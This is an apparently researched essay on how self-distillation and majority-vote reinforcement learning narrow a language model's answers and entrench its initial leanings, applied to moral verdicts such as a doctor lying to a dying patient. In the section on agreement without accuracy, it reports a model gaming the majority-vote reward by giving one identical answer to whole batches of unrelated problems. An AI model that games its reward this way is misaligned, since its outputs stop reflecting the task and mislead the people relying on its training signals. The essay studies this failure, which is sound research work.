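The model became more accurate but lost a third of the variety among its correct programs. In a smaller measurement, with 16 programs per task, variety fell in every round. Every program counted had passed its tests, so the lost variety was among answers with merit. The evidence is limited because Long and colleagues trained each version only once, and two programs with different structures may use the same algorithm. On a separate benchmark, HumanEval+, the trained model's variety did not fall.

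Part of the loss probably came from how the model generated its training data. Long and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, which favors common answers before training begins. When they used a temperature of 1.5 with a different cutoff, the model kept about 93% of its variety in the 16-program measurement instead of 77%, but its accuracy fell by almost two percentage points.

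Chance can also remove rare answers, even when sampling does not favor the common ones. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that repeated self-distillation can lower expected entropy even though the expected change in the model's parameters is zero. The proof requires entropy to be concave along each update. For example, if sampling noise moves a 60/40 split to 65/35 or 55/45 with equal probability, the average split is still 60/40, but average entropy falls from 0.971 to 0.963.

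*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a limit in which one answer ends up with all the probability, and each answer's chance of being that answer equals its initial share. "Permissible" would then be the only remaining verdict in 60% of training runs, and "wrong" in 40%. This is weaker than the premise that self-generated targets favor the initial lean, because the majority verdict's share does not grow on average across runs. Every run still loses one of the two verdicts, for reasons unrelated to its merit.

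Very rare verdicts are at risk sooner. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the probability that an answer with probability s is missing from M independent samples as (1 − s)ᴹ. A verdict that the model gives 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of batches of 16 replies. It could return later, since a language model rarely assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero, but it gets no direct support in the rounds where it is missing.

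One form of self-distillation systematically favors the model's initial lean. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model and is shown one of the model's own correct answers. Common answers appear more often as demonstrations, and the teacher then gives higher probability to answers that resemble them. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, the trained model settled on whichever group it had slightly favored at the start, even when it was penalized for moving away from its starting point. A small language model trained with this method to find paths through graphs did well on single attempts but used the fewest kinds of route, and it failed on graphs that required the neglected ones.

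Larger models show a similar pattern. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) cites a measurement in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success on single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its success within 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. This loss is not inevitable. Experiments on chemistry questions in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) show that a slowly changing teacher, or a different measure of the distance between teacher and student, can offset the fall in entropy. These settings preserve more of the model's answers, but they would preserve a mistake about the fifth patient as readily as a justified exception.

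## Rewarding the answer a model gives most often

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A majority-vote reward goes to whichever answer the model gives most often, so it works like a hard pseudo-label that the model keeps recalculating. The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025). It trains a model on the same questions it has to answer, without an answer key. In their main experiments, each question went through four steps:

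1. The model writes 64 replies.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each reply and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the replies for training and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. Training raises the probability of the rewarded replies and lowers that of the others. The next time the question comes up, the updated model votes again.

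This worked well on mathematics. On AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 problems, the small open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over three mathematics sets and one science set rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. The trained models also did better in single attempts than the original models did by majority vote. Some questions with a wrong initial majority must therefore have moved toward the right answer, which could not happen if training only reinforced the initial majority answer to each question. Zuo and colleagues credit the repeated voting, since a model that improves also produces better labels.

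### Eight votes on the doctor question

Suppose a model still answers the doctor question "permissible" with probability 0.6 and "wrong" with probability 0.4. A developer samples eight replies and breaks ties at random. "Wrong" wins a majority with probability 0.17 and ties with probability 0.23, so the minority verdict is rewarded first with probability 0.17 + 0.23/2, or about 0.29. With 64 replies, this falls to about 0.05.

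In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) write out the training step for a simplified version in which each answer is a single token. The update compares each reply's reward with the average reward in its group. If there are two possible verdicts and a share f of the replies supports the winner, one step moves the log-odds toward the winner by 2ηf(1 − f), where η is the step size. A 5–3 vote moves them by 0.47η, a 7–1 vote by 0.22η and a unanimous vote not at all. Close votes therefore have the largest effect, even though they are the most likely to come out differently in another sample.

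From a 60/40 split, the average step is 0.15η toward "permissible", with a standard deviation of 0.40η. The noise in any single step is larger than the average, but over many steps the average adds up faster than the noise. The average step also grows at first as "permissible" becomes more likely.

### The lock-in law

Hwang and colleagues calculated which answer eventually wins. They say that a question locks into an answer when that answer is the first to reach a probability of 0.95. For two close leaders, and a separate adjustable score for each answer, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

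P(W = runner-up) ≈ Φᶜ(ζ₀ / (σ̄√η)).

The approximation becomes exact as the step size shrinks toward zero, with the gap shrinking in proportion to √η. The symbols mean the following:

- W is the winner, the answer that the question locks into.
- ζ₀ is the initial gap, the log-odds of the leader against the runner-up. For the doctor question it is 0.405.
- η is the effective step size, which is the learning rate multiplied by a measure of how strongly a change in the model's parameters moves the gap.
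- σ̄ is the accumulated noise from sampling the votes.
- Φᶜ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds x.

The noise term σ̄ is given by σ̄² = ∫₀^∞ v(t) exp(−2I(t)) dt, where t is the number of steps times η, v(t) is the variance of one step's change in the gap at a tie, divided by η², and I(t) is the growth rate of a small gap, integrated from 0 to t. The exponential gives later noise less weight because by then the gap has usually grown too large for a few stray votes to reverse. For two verdicts and eight votes, v stays at 0.198 and the growth rate at 0.410, so σ̄ ≈ 0.49.

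In the main experiments the median η was 0.1. With that value, the law gives these probabilities for a yes/no moral question:

| Initial split | First vote rewards the minority verdict | Minority verdict locks in |
|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 55/45 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 60/40 | 0.29 | under 0.01 |

In the doctor case, "wrong" wins more than a quarter of first votes but almost never wins in the end. This supports the premise that self-generated targets favor the initial lean, except near a tie, where chance strongly affects the outcome. Like the earlier update rules, the formula has no term for an answer's merit. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a simpler result: training drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is right. That analysis assumes the most likely answer always gets the reward, so it leaves out the sampling noise that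 sometimes lets a runner-up win.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the law with a simulated question with ten options and two close leaders. With eight votes and η = 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the runs, as the formula predicts. In 90% of 4,000 runs, the leading answer changed for the last time long before the typical run locked in. They also trained real models on sets of questions for 300 steps, and no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 questions that locked in. A developer who wants to preserve a minority verdict would therefore have to intervene early, while both verdicts are still common.

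These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, one-letter answers, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The law may not hold for a model that writes several paragraphs about the patient before giving a verdict.

### How the initial leader can lose

In a real network, the scores of all the answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers one score can also lower another. Hwang and colleagues account for this by replacing ζ₀ in the formula with ζ₀ + B and adjusting the noise term. B is the total effect of updates to the trailing answers on the gap between the two leading answers.

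Suppose the model sometimes answers the doctor question with "it depends", but less often than "permissible" or "wrong". Training on the votes then makes "it depends" less likely. If the model produces "it depends" and "permissible" through much the same parameters, "permissible" becomes less likely too. B is then negative, and if its magnitude exceeds the initial gap, "wrong" becomes the likelier winner even though it started behind. The boundary between the two outcomes is no longer at an even split between "permissible" and "wrong".

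To test this, Hwang and colleagues took 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and measured how each model's parameters linked the options. They then simulated training to predict its outcomes, and fixed the predictions before running the actual training. The predictions' mean squared error was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The formula with the shift did almost as well as the simulation on questions where the two leading options were expected to stay ahead. The formula without the shift did so badly that its step size had to be increased 12 to 40 times to fit. The predicted probabilities ranked the outcomes well, but Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the probabilities were accurate in absolute terms.

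Questions trained together also affect each other through shared parameters. In sets of 64 questions, the initially most common answer won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. An initial lean can therefore lose more often than sampling noise alone would suggest. This weakens the premise about initial leans, but it doesn't show that better answers win, since a runner-up that wins because of shared parameters isn't necessarily the better answer.

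### Agreement without accuracy

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a vote can go wrong. The sample may not reflect the answer the model gives most often, or that answer may itself be incorrect. Drawing more samples fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. If "wrong" is the better-supported verdict on the doctor question, eight votes choose the other label 71% of the time, and 64 votes choose it 95% of the time.

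Their clearest example of collapse is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. As the model adapted to the exam, the average share of replies that gave the most frequent answer rose toward one, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had started at only 0.8%, though, so it had little accuracy to lose. The results for TTRL on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro are more informative:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
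|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | collapsed during training |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% |

The smallest model's final score is roughly what guessing among ten options would give. The three models with the lowest initial accuracy got worse and the other two improved, which fits the idea that voting amplifies whatever the model mostly gets right or wrong. Five models are too few to show how accurate a model must be at the start for voting to help, and these five differ in more than their starting accuracy.

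In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a more extreme failure. Accuracy rose early in training and then dropped sharply, while the number of different final answers in each batch shrank. Eventually the model gave the same final answer to entire batches of unrelated mathematics problems. That earns the full reward because all the replies to each problem agree. A model that called every action "permissible" would also earn the full reward on every moral question.

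Training can also remove correct minority answers before any collapse. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by majority vote on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems. The share of single attempts that were correct rose from 17.5% to 21.1%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 49.4% to 31.3%, or from 41 problems to 26. A few of the 41 may have been lucky guesses that would not recur anyway, but this is still a large loss of correct, uncommon answers that average accuracy does not show.

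GRPO, a common training algorithm, increases the penalty on each dissenting reply. It divides each reply's difference from the group's average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a 5–3 vote, each dissenting reply then gets a score of −1.29, and in a 7–1 vote the lone dissenter gets −2.65. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that this penalty grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%, while the score for each agreeing reply falls to zero, and attributes the loss of variety to this imbalance. But there are also fewer dissenting replies to penalize, so under the simplified update above, the total push on the verdict still shrinks as agreement rises.

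A developer who has an answer key can catch the problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares the average majority-vote reward with the average reward the model would get if its answers were graded against the key. When the two diverge, the model is learning to earn the majority-vote reward in ways that make its answers less accurate. The doctor question has no answer key, so a developer can calculate only the majority-vote reward, which rises as the model's answers become more uniform.

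The same work also measures how often individual rewards are correct, which can be fairly high even when the label is wrong. Suppose that eight replies to a mathematics problem give the answers 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and the right answer is 3. The most common answer, 7, becomes the label, so the three replies with 7 are wrongly rewarded and the reply with 3 wrongly gets nothing. The other four replies are wrong and get nothing, as they should. But on a yes/no moral question, if the majority verdict is mistaken, every reward is mistaken too. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that in mathematics, errors on different questions partly cancel. If the same is true of moral questions, wrong votes may still do little harm across a batch.

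### Abstaining when the vote is close

One fix is to give no positive reward when the vote is indecisive, to avoid training on a wrong answer that happens to come first in a scattered vote. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, reward the top answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points.

The rule needs only the votes, so a developer could apply it to moral questions. With two verdicts, the leader always has at least 50%, so only the lead matters. With eight votes, a 5–3 split has a lead of 25 points and passes, so only a tie fails. With 64 votes from a model split 60/40, the rule rewards "permissible" about 69% of the time, abstains about 31% of the time and rewards "wrong" about 0.3% of the time. Without the rule, "wrong" would be rewarded 5% of the time. The minority verdict is rewarded on this question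 only when sampling happens to favor it, and abstaining removes most of those cases.

The method also gives a negative reward to an answer with less than 12.5% of the votes if the replies that lead to it have at least average token entropy, meaning that the model was less sure of its wording. It does not penalize rare answers that the model reaches confidently. But an unusual moral verdict may need careful, hesitant reasoning, and the rule would penalize the verdict for that hesitation.

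On problems with answer keys, the method mostly helps. With 32 votes, it brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 26.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% for TTRL. The model's average over five tests was 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for TTRL, mainly because TTRL broke down on Minerva, scoring 14.5% to the method's 41.6%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the method did slightly worse than TTRL on Minerva.

### Masking the answer tokens

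Ye and colleagues trace the collapse to the few tokens that state the final answer. During majority-vote training, the model's probabilities for those tokens moved away from their original values much faster than its probabilities for the reasoning. Their fix still calculates the reward from the votes but doesn't use it to adjust the answer tokens' probabilities directly. Training can then increase the reward only by changing the model's reasoning. When they applied a quarter of the usual update to the answer tokens, training remained stable, but at three quarters it soon collapsed.

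The full method, which also has the model compare pairs of its own solutions, averaged 43.3% across nine tests with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41.4% for majority voting and 43.9% for training with true answers. In the AMC experiment, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell to 41.0% instead of 31.3%. Masking and the accompanying changes therefore kept many, but not all, of the uncommon correct answers.

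Masking requires a program that can identify which words are the answer. For a moral question, the developer could ask the model to put its verdict on a separate last line. Masking that line would remove the easiest way for the model to learn to write "permissible" regardless of the case. But the reward would still favor whatever reasoning tends to end in the majority verdict. In the earlier example, passages about the patient's fear would still replace those about trust, and the model would stop producing both the minority verdict and the considerations that supported it.

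Ye and colleagues also replace the 0-or-1 reward with each answer's share of the votes. In a 5–3 vote on the doctor question, the rewards become 0.625 and 0.375 instead of 1 and 0, so the minority answer gets partial credit. But GRPO then rescales the rewards by their average and spread, which makes the scores identical in the two versions. With two possible verdicts, the softer reward makes a difference only when the vote is tied.

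Some moral questions may have more than one defensible verdict, and neither repair is designed for them. *MS-TTRL* (2026) examines test-time training on questions with several valid answers, where a method must judge correctness and preserve variety. It notes that most existing methods still rely on how often the model gives an answer to choose the label or estimate confidence.

### Checking answers with a tool

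A tool can add evidence from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model turns each solution into a short computer program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes. Suppose five solutions answer 12 and three answer 15, and only the three pass the check. If solutions that pass count double, 15 wins by six votes to five, and training rewards the minority answer.

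With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% under TTRL to 20.8%. On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, accuracy rose less, from 73.0% to 74.6%. Within that set, it rose by two percentage points on the hardest problems and by 0.2 on the easiest. The tool helped more where majorities were more often wrong.

The method depends on claims that a tool can check. The researchers also applied it to logic puzzles, using a solver instead of a program. On moral questions, a tool could check some of the claims a reply relies on. If most replies permit the lie because they assume the patient never asked about her prognosis, and the case description says she did, the method could give more weight to the replies that got this right. A logic solver could also confirm that two duties conflict, as it did for the dilemmas from novels. But no program can calculate whether sparing the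 patient distress outweighs being honest with her. A developer could use a fixed list of principles or a panel of people to check replies, so the training target would no longer come from the model alone. The developer would have to defend the choice of principles or panel, since that choice could decide which verdict gets the extra votes.

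## Independent errors, shared errors and moral judgments

So far the algebra has mostly treated each question separately, as if only its own votes affected what the model learned about it. In practice, a developer trains the model on hundreds of questions at once and adjusts parameters that all of them share. The votes on the other questions in the batch, which may be right, can then counteract a wrong vote on the doctor question.

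In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang tested this on mathematics problems by comparing a majority-vote reward with a reward for matching the answer key. Each problem produces a gradient, a list of small parameter changes that would make the rewarded replies more likely and the others less likely. A training step adds up the gradients of the whole batch, which for their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, meant 256 problems with 16 replies each. On the three models where they measured it, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem once the batch held 64 problems. A wrong label therefore barely affects its own problem, and the harm depends on whether the gradients from many wrong labels change the model in the same direction.

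### Comparing the two updates

The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Even two answer-key updates have a cosine well below 1 if they come from different problems, because most of each gradient is specific to its problem. The researchers therefore split the problems into random halves and calculated three cosines:

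- X compares the majority-vote update on one half with the answer-key update on the other.
- Y compares the answer-key updates on the two halves.
- Z compares the majority-vote updates on the two halves.

Y shows how much agreement is possible, so majority voting does as well as it can when X is close to Y. To remove the effect of which problems happened to fall in which half, they calculated

c∞ = X / √(YZ),

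which estimates the cosine that the two kinds of update would approach with an unlimited supply of problems. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, so c∞ is about 1.00. On all five models the estimate lay between 1.00 and 1.01 (sampling error can push it slightly above 1). The two Llama models gave less precise results, with 95% intervals that reach down to 0.92 and 0.94.

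These comparisons leave out problems on which all 16 replies were right or all were wrong, because the answer key then gives no reason to prefer one reply to another. This excluded 92 of the 256 problems in the main batch. The result therefore provides little evidence about questions that the model never answers correctly.

### How other problems correct a wrong vote

In the first training batch, 76 of the compared problems had a wrong majority answer. The majority-vote update for the whole batch still raised the expected answer-key reward on 82% of them. The calculation assumes a very small step, so it doesn't mean that 82% of the answers became right. The improvement on a mislabeled problem came almost entirely from the rest of the batch. The other problems added 0.075 to the cosine between the update and the direction that would have helped the mislabeled problem, almost the same as the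 0.074 they would have added with correct labels. The problem's own wrong label added 0.007.

Actual training gave similar results on a smaller scale. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a separate test set. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, or about 20%. Chance differences between samples would account for about 7%. Almost none of these problems were in the training data, so the model must have improved on them through what it learned from other problems.

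This counts against the premise that self-generated targets favor the initial lean, at least for training on a varied batch. But some of what the problems share may have little to do with mathematics. When training began, the program could find a final answer in 67% of the replies, and in the answer-key run this rose to 84% by the eighth step. Both rewards give nothing to a reply without a readable answer, so both train the model to finish with one. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

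### When errors cancel

To explain the agreement, the researchers divide the majority-vote update into a part along the answer-key update and a part at right angles to it. If the part along the answer-key update is merely shorter, training slows down but keeps its direction. The part at right angles, which they call misdirection, takes the model somewhere else. Let R be the length of that part divided by the length of the answer-key update. They prove that

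R² = ε × (sₑ² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

The symbols mean the following:

- B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority.
- sₑ is the typical size of the error on one mislabeled question, counting only the part at right angles, and s_g is the typical size of an answer-key gradient.
- ρₑ is the error coherence, the degree to which the errors on different questions push the parameters in the same direction. It is zero if their directions are unrelated.
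- ρ_g is the same measure for the answer-key gradients.

Pushes in unrelated directions mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number, while the sum of pushes that share a direction eventually grows in proportion to their number. If the errors are unrelated and the correct gradients share a direction, misdirection shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If the errors also share a direction, misdirection levels off at ε(sₑ/s_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g) as the batch grows.

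For example, suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, sₑ equals s_g and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R falls from 0.22 for a batch of 256 questions to 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as coherent as the correct gradients, R falls only from 0.35 to 0.30.

In the mathematics experiments, the errors were nearly unrelated to each other. On problems with a wrong majority, coherence was 0.0066 for the answer-key gradients and 0.0002 for the errors, no higher than for randomly assigned rewards.

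### Random mistakes and a common rule

Wilson and colleagues also damaged the answer key's rewards on purpose, using the same replies from Qwen3-1.7B-Base each time. In one version they flipped a share of the rewards at random. In the other they flipped about the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct replies wrong and the shortest incorrect replies right. The resulting values of c∞ were:

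| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The figure for random flips at 30% is too noisy for a confidence interval, but it is consistent with a proof that independent flips at any rate below one half leave the expected direction of the update unchanged. They do shorten it, and at 30% the expected update is only 40% as long as the original. With the length rule at 30%, the update points slightly away from the correct one.

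Rewards that favor one kind of reply on every problem also fell short. Rewarding replies for their length alone gave a c∞ of −0.415, so that update pointed away from the correct one. Rewarding the most confident answer gave 0.975 and rewarding the most frequent answer gave 0.997, so frequency was a slightly better source of labels than confidence on these problems.

The equivalence holds for each step but not for a whole training run. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% when training used voting and to 84.5% when it used the answer key. Doubling the batch did not reliably close the gap at an earlier checkpoint. Over the nine steps the researchers examined, errors from different steps pointed slightly in the same direction and accumulated somewhat faster than unrelated errors would. The researchers expect voting to do worse when training repeats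 the same questions until the errors build up. The experiments that produced lock-in on single questions did repeat the same questions, so the two sets of results are compatible.

### Why repeated samples are not a jury

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classical argument for trusting a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its two conditions: each judge is right with the same probability, above one half, and the judges are right or wrong independently of each other. A larger odd-numbered group is then more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With eleven judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so voting makes the group less accurate than a single judge.

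Eleven replies from one model do not meet the conditions, even though the software draws them separately. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 60%, the same as the judges'. But a majority of eleven replies is right on only 66% of the questions, and adding replies cannot raise this above 67%, because on the harder third they make the wrong answer more likely to win.

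The replies come from the same parameters, training text and prompt, so their errors may not be independent. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List describe the same problem in human juries. They argue that Condorcet's independence condition rarely holds in a courtroom, because the jurors all respond to one body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors won't make a correct verdict more likely.

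One recent result seems to favor independence. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected none when answers were drawn separately from one model, but did when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. This suggests that a developer who puts the same moral examples before every question could give the errors a common source. The result is weaker evidence that errors are unrelated, because the method looks for errors that vary together between passes and would miss a misconception that affects the model equally in every pass.

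Using several models instead of one helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 human annotators. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

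where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for the accuracy of a correlated majority. If Condorcet's eleven judges had correlations as high as Kohli's models, they would be worth 2.2 votes and their majority would be right about 62% of the time instead of 75%.

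Other tests also show that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Agreement between models is different from error coherence, which concerns how errors on different questions affect one model. Two models could make the same mistake on every question even if the mistakes on different questions were unrelated. But in Kohli's experiment, just over half of the confusions on items that all nine models got wrong came from answering "contradiction" too readily. This tendency resembles the length rule because it biases answers to many questions in a similar way.

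### Evidence of shared moral leanings

Moral errors could each have their own cause, like mistakes in arithmetic, or they could come from a general tendency to give some considerations too much weight. The available studies measure such tendencies, but most do not address whether those tendencies are mistaken.

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgments to concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. They had GPT-4o write 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each of six foundations. Nine models from 2024 or earlier then chose among the actions, which the researchers presented in random order. If the models had no preference, each foundation would get about 17% of the choices. Five of the models chose as follows:

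| Model | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Authority | Sanctity | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 33% | 18% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude-3.5 | 28% | 37% | 15% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 31% | 34% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 31% | 29% | 13% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3-70b | 31% | 17% | 7% | 37% | 3% | 6% |

Care and fairness were the two most popular foundations for eight of the nine models. Llama-3-70b was the exception, with authority first. Loyalty never got more than 6%.

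The profile depends partly on the form of the question. GPT-4o chose the sanctity option 7% of the time when it had six options, but agreed to that action 83% of the time when the researchers offered it alone. The dilemmas may also favor some foundations. GPT-4o both wrote and graded them, and Jotautaitė and colleagues say it was hard to make all six options equally compelling.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the general finding. It compares models with a human baseline and reports that most give more weight to care and fairness than people do. Each developer's larger models are further from the baseline than its smaller ones, although models from different developers also differ systematically.

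In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave the same 500 moral questions to human annotators and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Pairs of models agreed on 91.2% of verdicts and pairs of annotators on 88.1%. The gap was larger for the reasons behind the verdicts. Models and annotators who judged an everyday action wrong could select from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. On a scale where 1 means identical selections, the overlap was 0.69 between models and 0.42 between annotators. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) similarly found that models draw on a narrower set of values than people do.

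The agreement has limits. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 scenarios. Without extended reasoning, all five gave the same verdict on 79. Agreement on the other 21 was near chance, partly because Madur grouped the scenarios by whether the models disagreed. Many of the 21 are cases that philosophers also dispute. Shared leanings may therefore lead models to the same verdict on most ordinary cases but leave them divided on the hard ones, where a minority judgment is most likely to have merit.

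### When a leaning counts as an error

These studies measure shared leanings. A shared leaning is a shared error only if it is mistaken, and a difference from the human average doesn't show that it is. In one dilemma from Jotautaitė and colleagues, a manager discovers a security flaw that could expose customers' personal data. The care option is to tell the affected users immediately, and the loyalty option is to fix the flaw with the team first. A model that rejects the loyalty option may undervalue loyalty, or it may be right that customers need to know.

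Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. Error coherence needs a similar assumption, because measuring it requires subtracting the correct update from the majority-vote update. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a society can construct the standard of correctness, as long as the standard existed before the vote and does not depend on it. The standard therefore need not be a moral fact independent of all human opinion. A panel's considered judgment could meet these conditions, but the model's own majority verdict could not.

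Suppose such a panel concludes that the model gives too much weight to sparing people distress. The model would then be wrong to favor "permissible" in the case of the dying patient, and wrong for the same reason about a nurse who tells a frightened patient that a painful procedure won't hurt. Majority voting on both cases would train the model to give even more weight to sparing distress. The other questions, which helped correct mislabeled problems in mathematics, would here help remove the minority verdict.

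Some evidence suggests that a model's parameters allow this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which simple linear methods could read moral foundations from a model's internal activations. If the model represents care similarly across many questions, training on those questions could strengthen care's influence on the answers to all of them. But being able to read a concept from the activations doesn't show that training acts through the same representation.

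Yes/no questions pose a further problem. If every reply gives a yes or no verdict, a wrong majority reverses every reward, so the gradient for that question is the exact opposite of the correct one. If the correct gradients for the mislabeled questions share a direction, such as giving more weight to honesty, the wrong gradients share the opposite direction and are just as coherent. We therefore can't assume that the mathematics result carries over to yes/no moral questions.

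Even then, the model need not get worse. Other questions in the batch may have correct majority answers that train it to give honesty more weight. If their combined effect is larger than that of the mislabeled questions, the model still improves, only more slowly. The risk is greatest when the model gets most questions about honesty wrong and the rest of the batch has little to do with honesty, because nothing then offsets the error.

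A developer can easily make some shared errors independent. A preference for whichever option comes first affects every question, as the length rule does, but it stops favoring any particular verdict if the developer shuffles the options separately for each reply. Shuffling would not remove a leaning toward comfort. The developer could add questions on which the model already favors honesty for good reasons, but choosing them requires deciding which reasons are good.

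Researchers could measure the coherence of moral errors without a full training run. They would need a panel's verdicts on a set of moral questions, and would then calculate the gradients for the same replies under those verdicts and under the model's majority verdicts. Wilson and colleagues did this only for mathematics, where the answer key is undisputed. If two panels disagreed about the importance of honesty, the same replies could give opposite results, because one panel would count a push toward comfort as an error and the other would count it as a correction.

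## Contradictions between linked judgments and which one gives way

Questions in a batch influence each other through shared parameters, but moral judgments are also linked logically. For example, a verdict on a case can contradict a principle the model affirms. Voting on each statement separately doesn't remove such a contradiction, and it can create one even when every voter is consistent.

### Three consistent doctors

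Suppose a doctor tells a dying patient, "There is still a lot we can do." The doctor is thinking of pain relief, but the patient hears a chance of recovery. Three colleagues judge the remark as follows:

| | Does the remark deceive the patient? | If it deceives her, is it wrong? | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second colleague | Yes | No | No |
| Third colleague | No | Yes | No |
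| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each colleague's views are consistent. The second thinks that kindness can justify deceiving a patient, and the third thinks that the remark is true and therefore deceives nobody. But the majority views contradict each other, because two of the three accept P (the remark deceives the patient), two accept "if P then Q" (if it deceives her, it is wrong), and two reject Q. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

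A developer who wants to follow the majority here can take a vote on the verdict, which gives "not wrong", or take a vote on each of the two premises and derive the verdict from them, which gives "wrong". Only the first colleague accepts both premises, so the full argument has no more supporters than its conclusion, even though the majority for each premise may make the premises look like the better guide.

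*Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on the dilemma, points out that real expert panels face it too. A developer who asks a panel for an independent standard of moral merit would first need to decide whether its members vote on principles or on cases.

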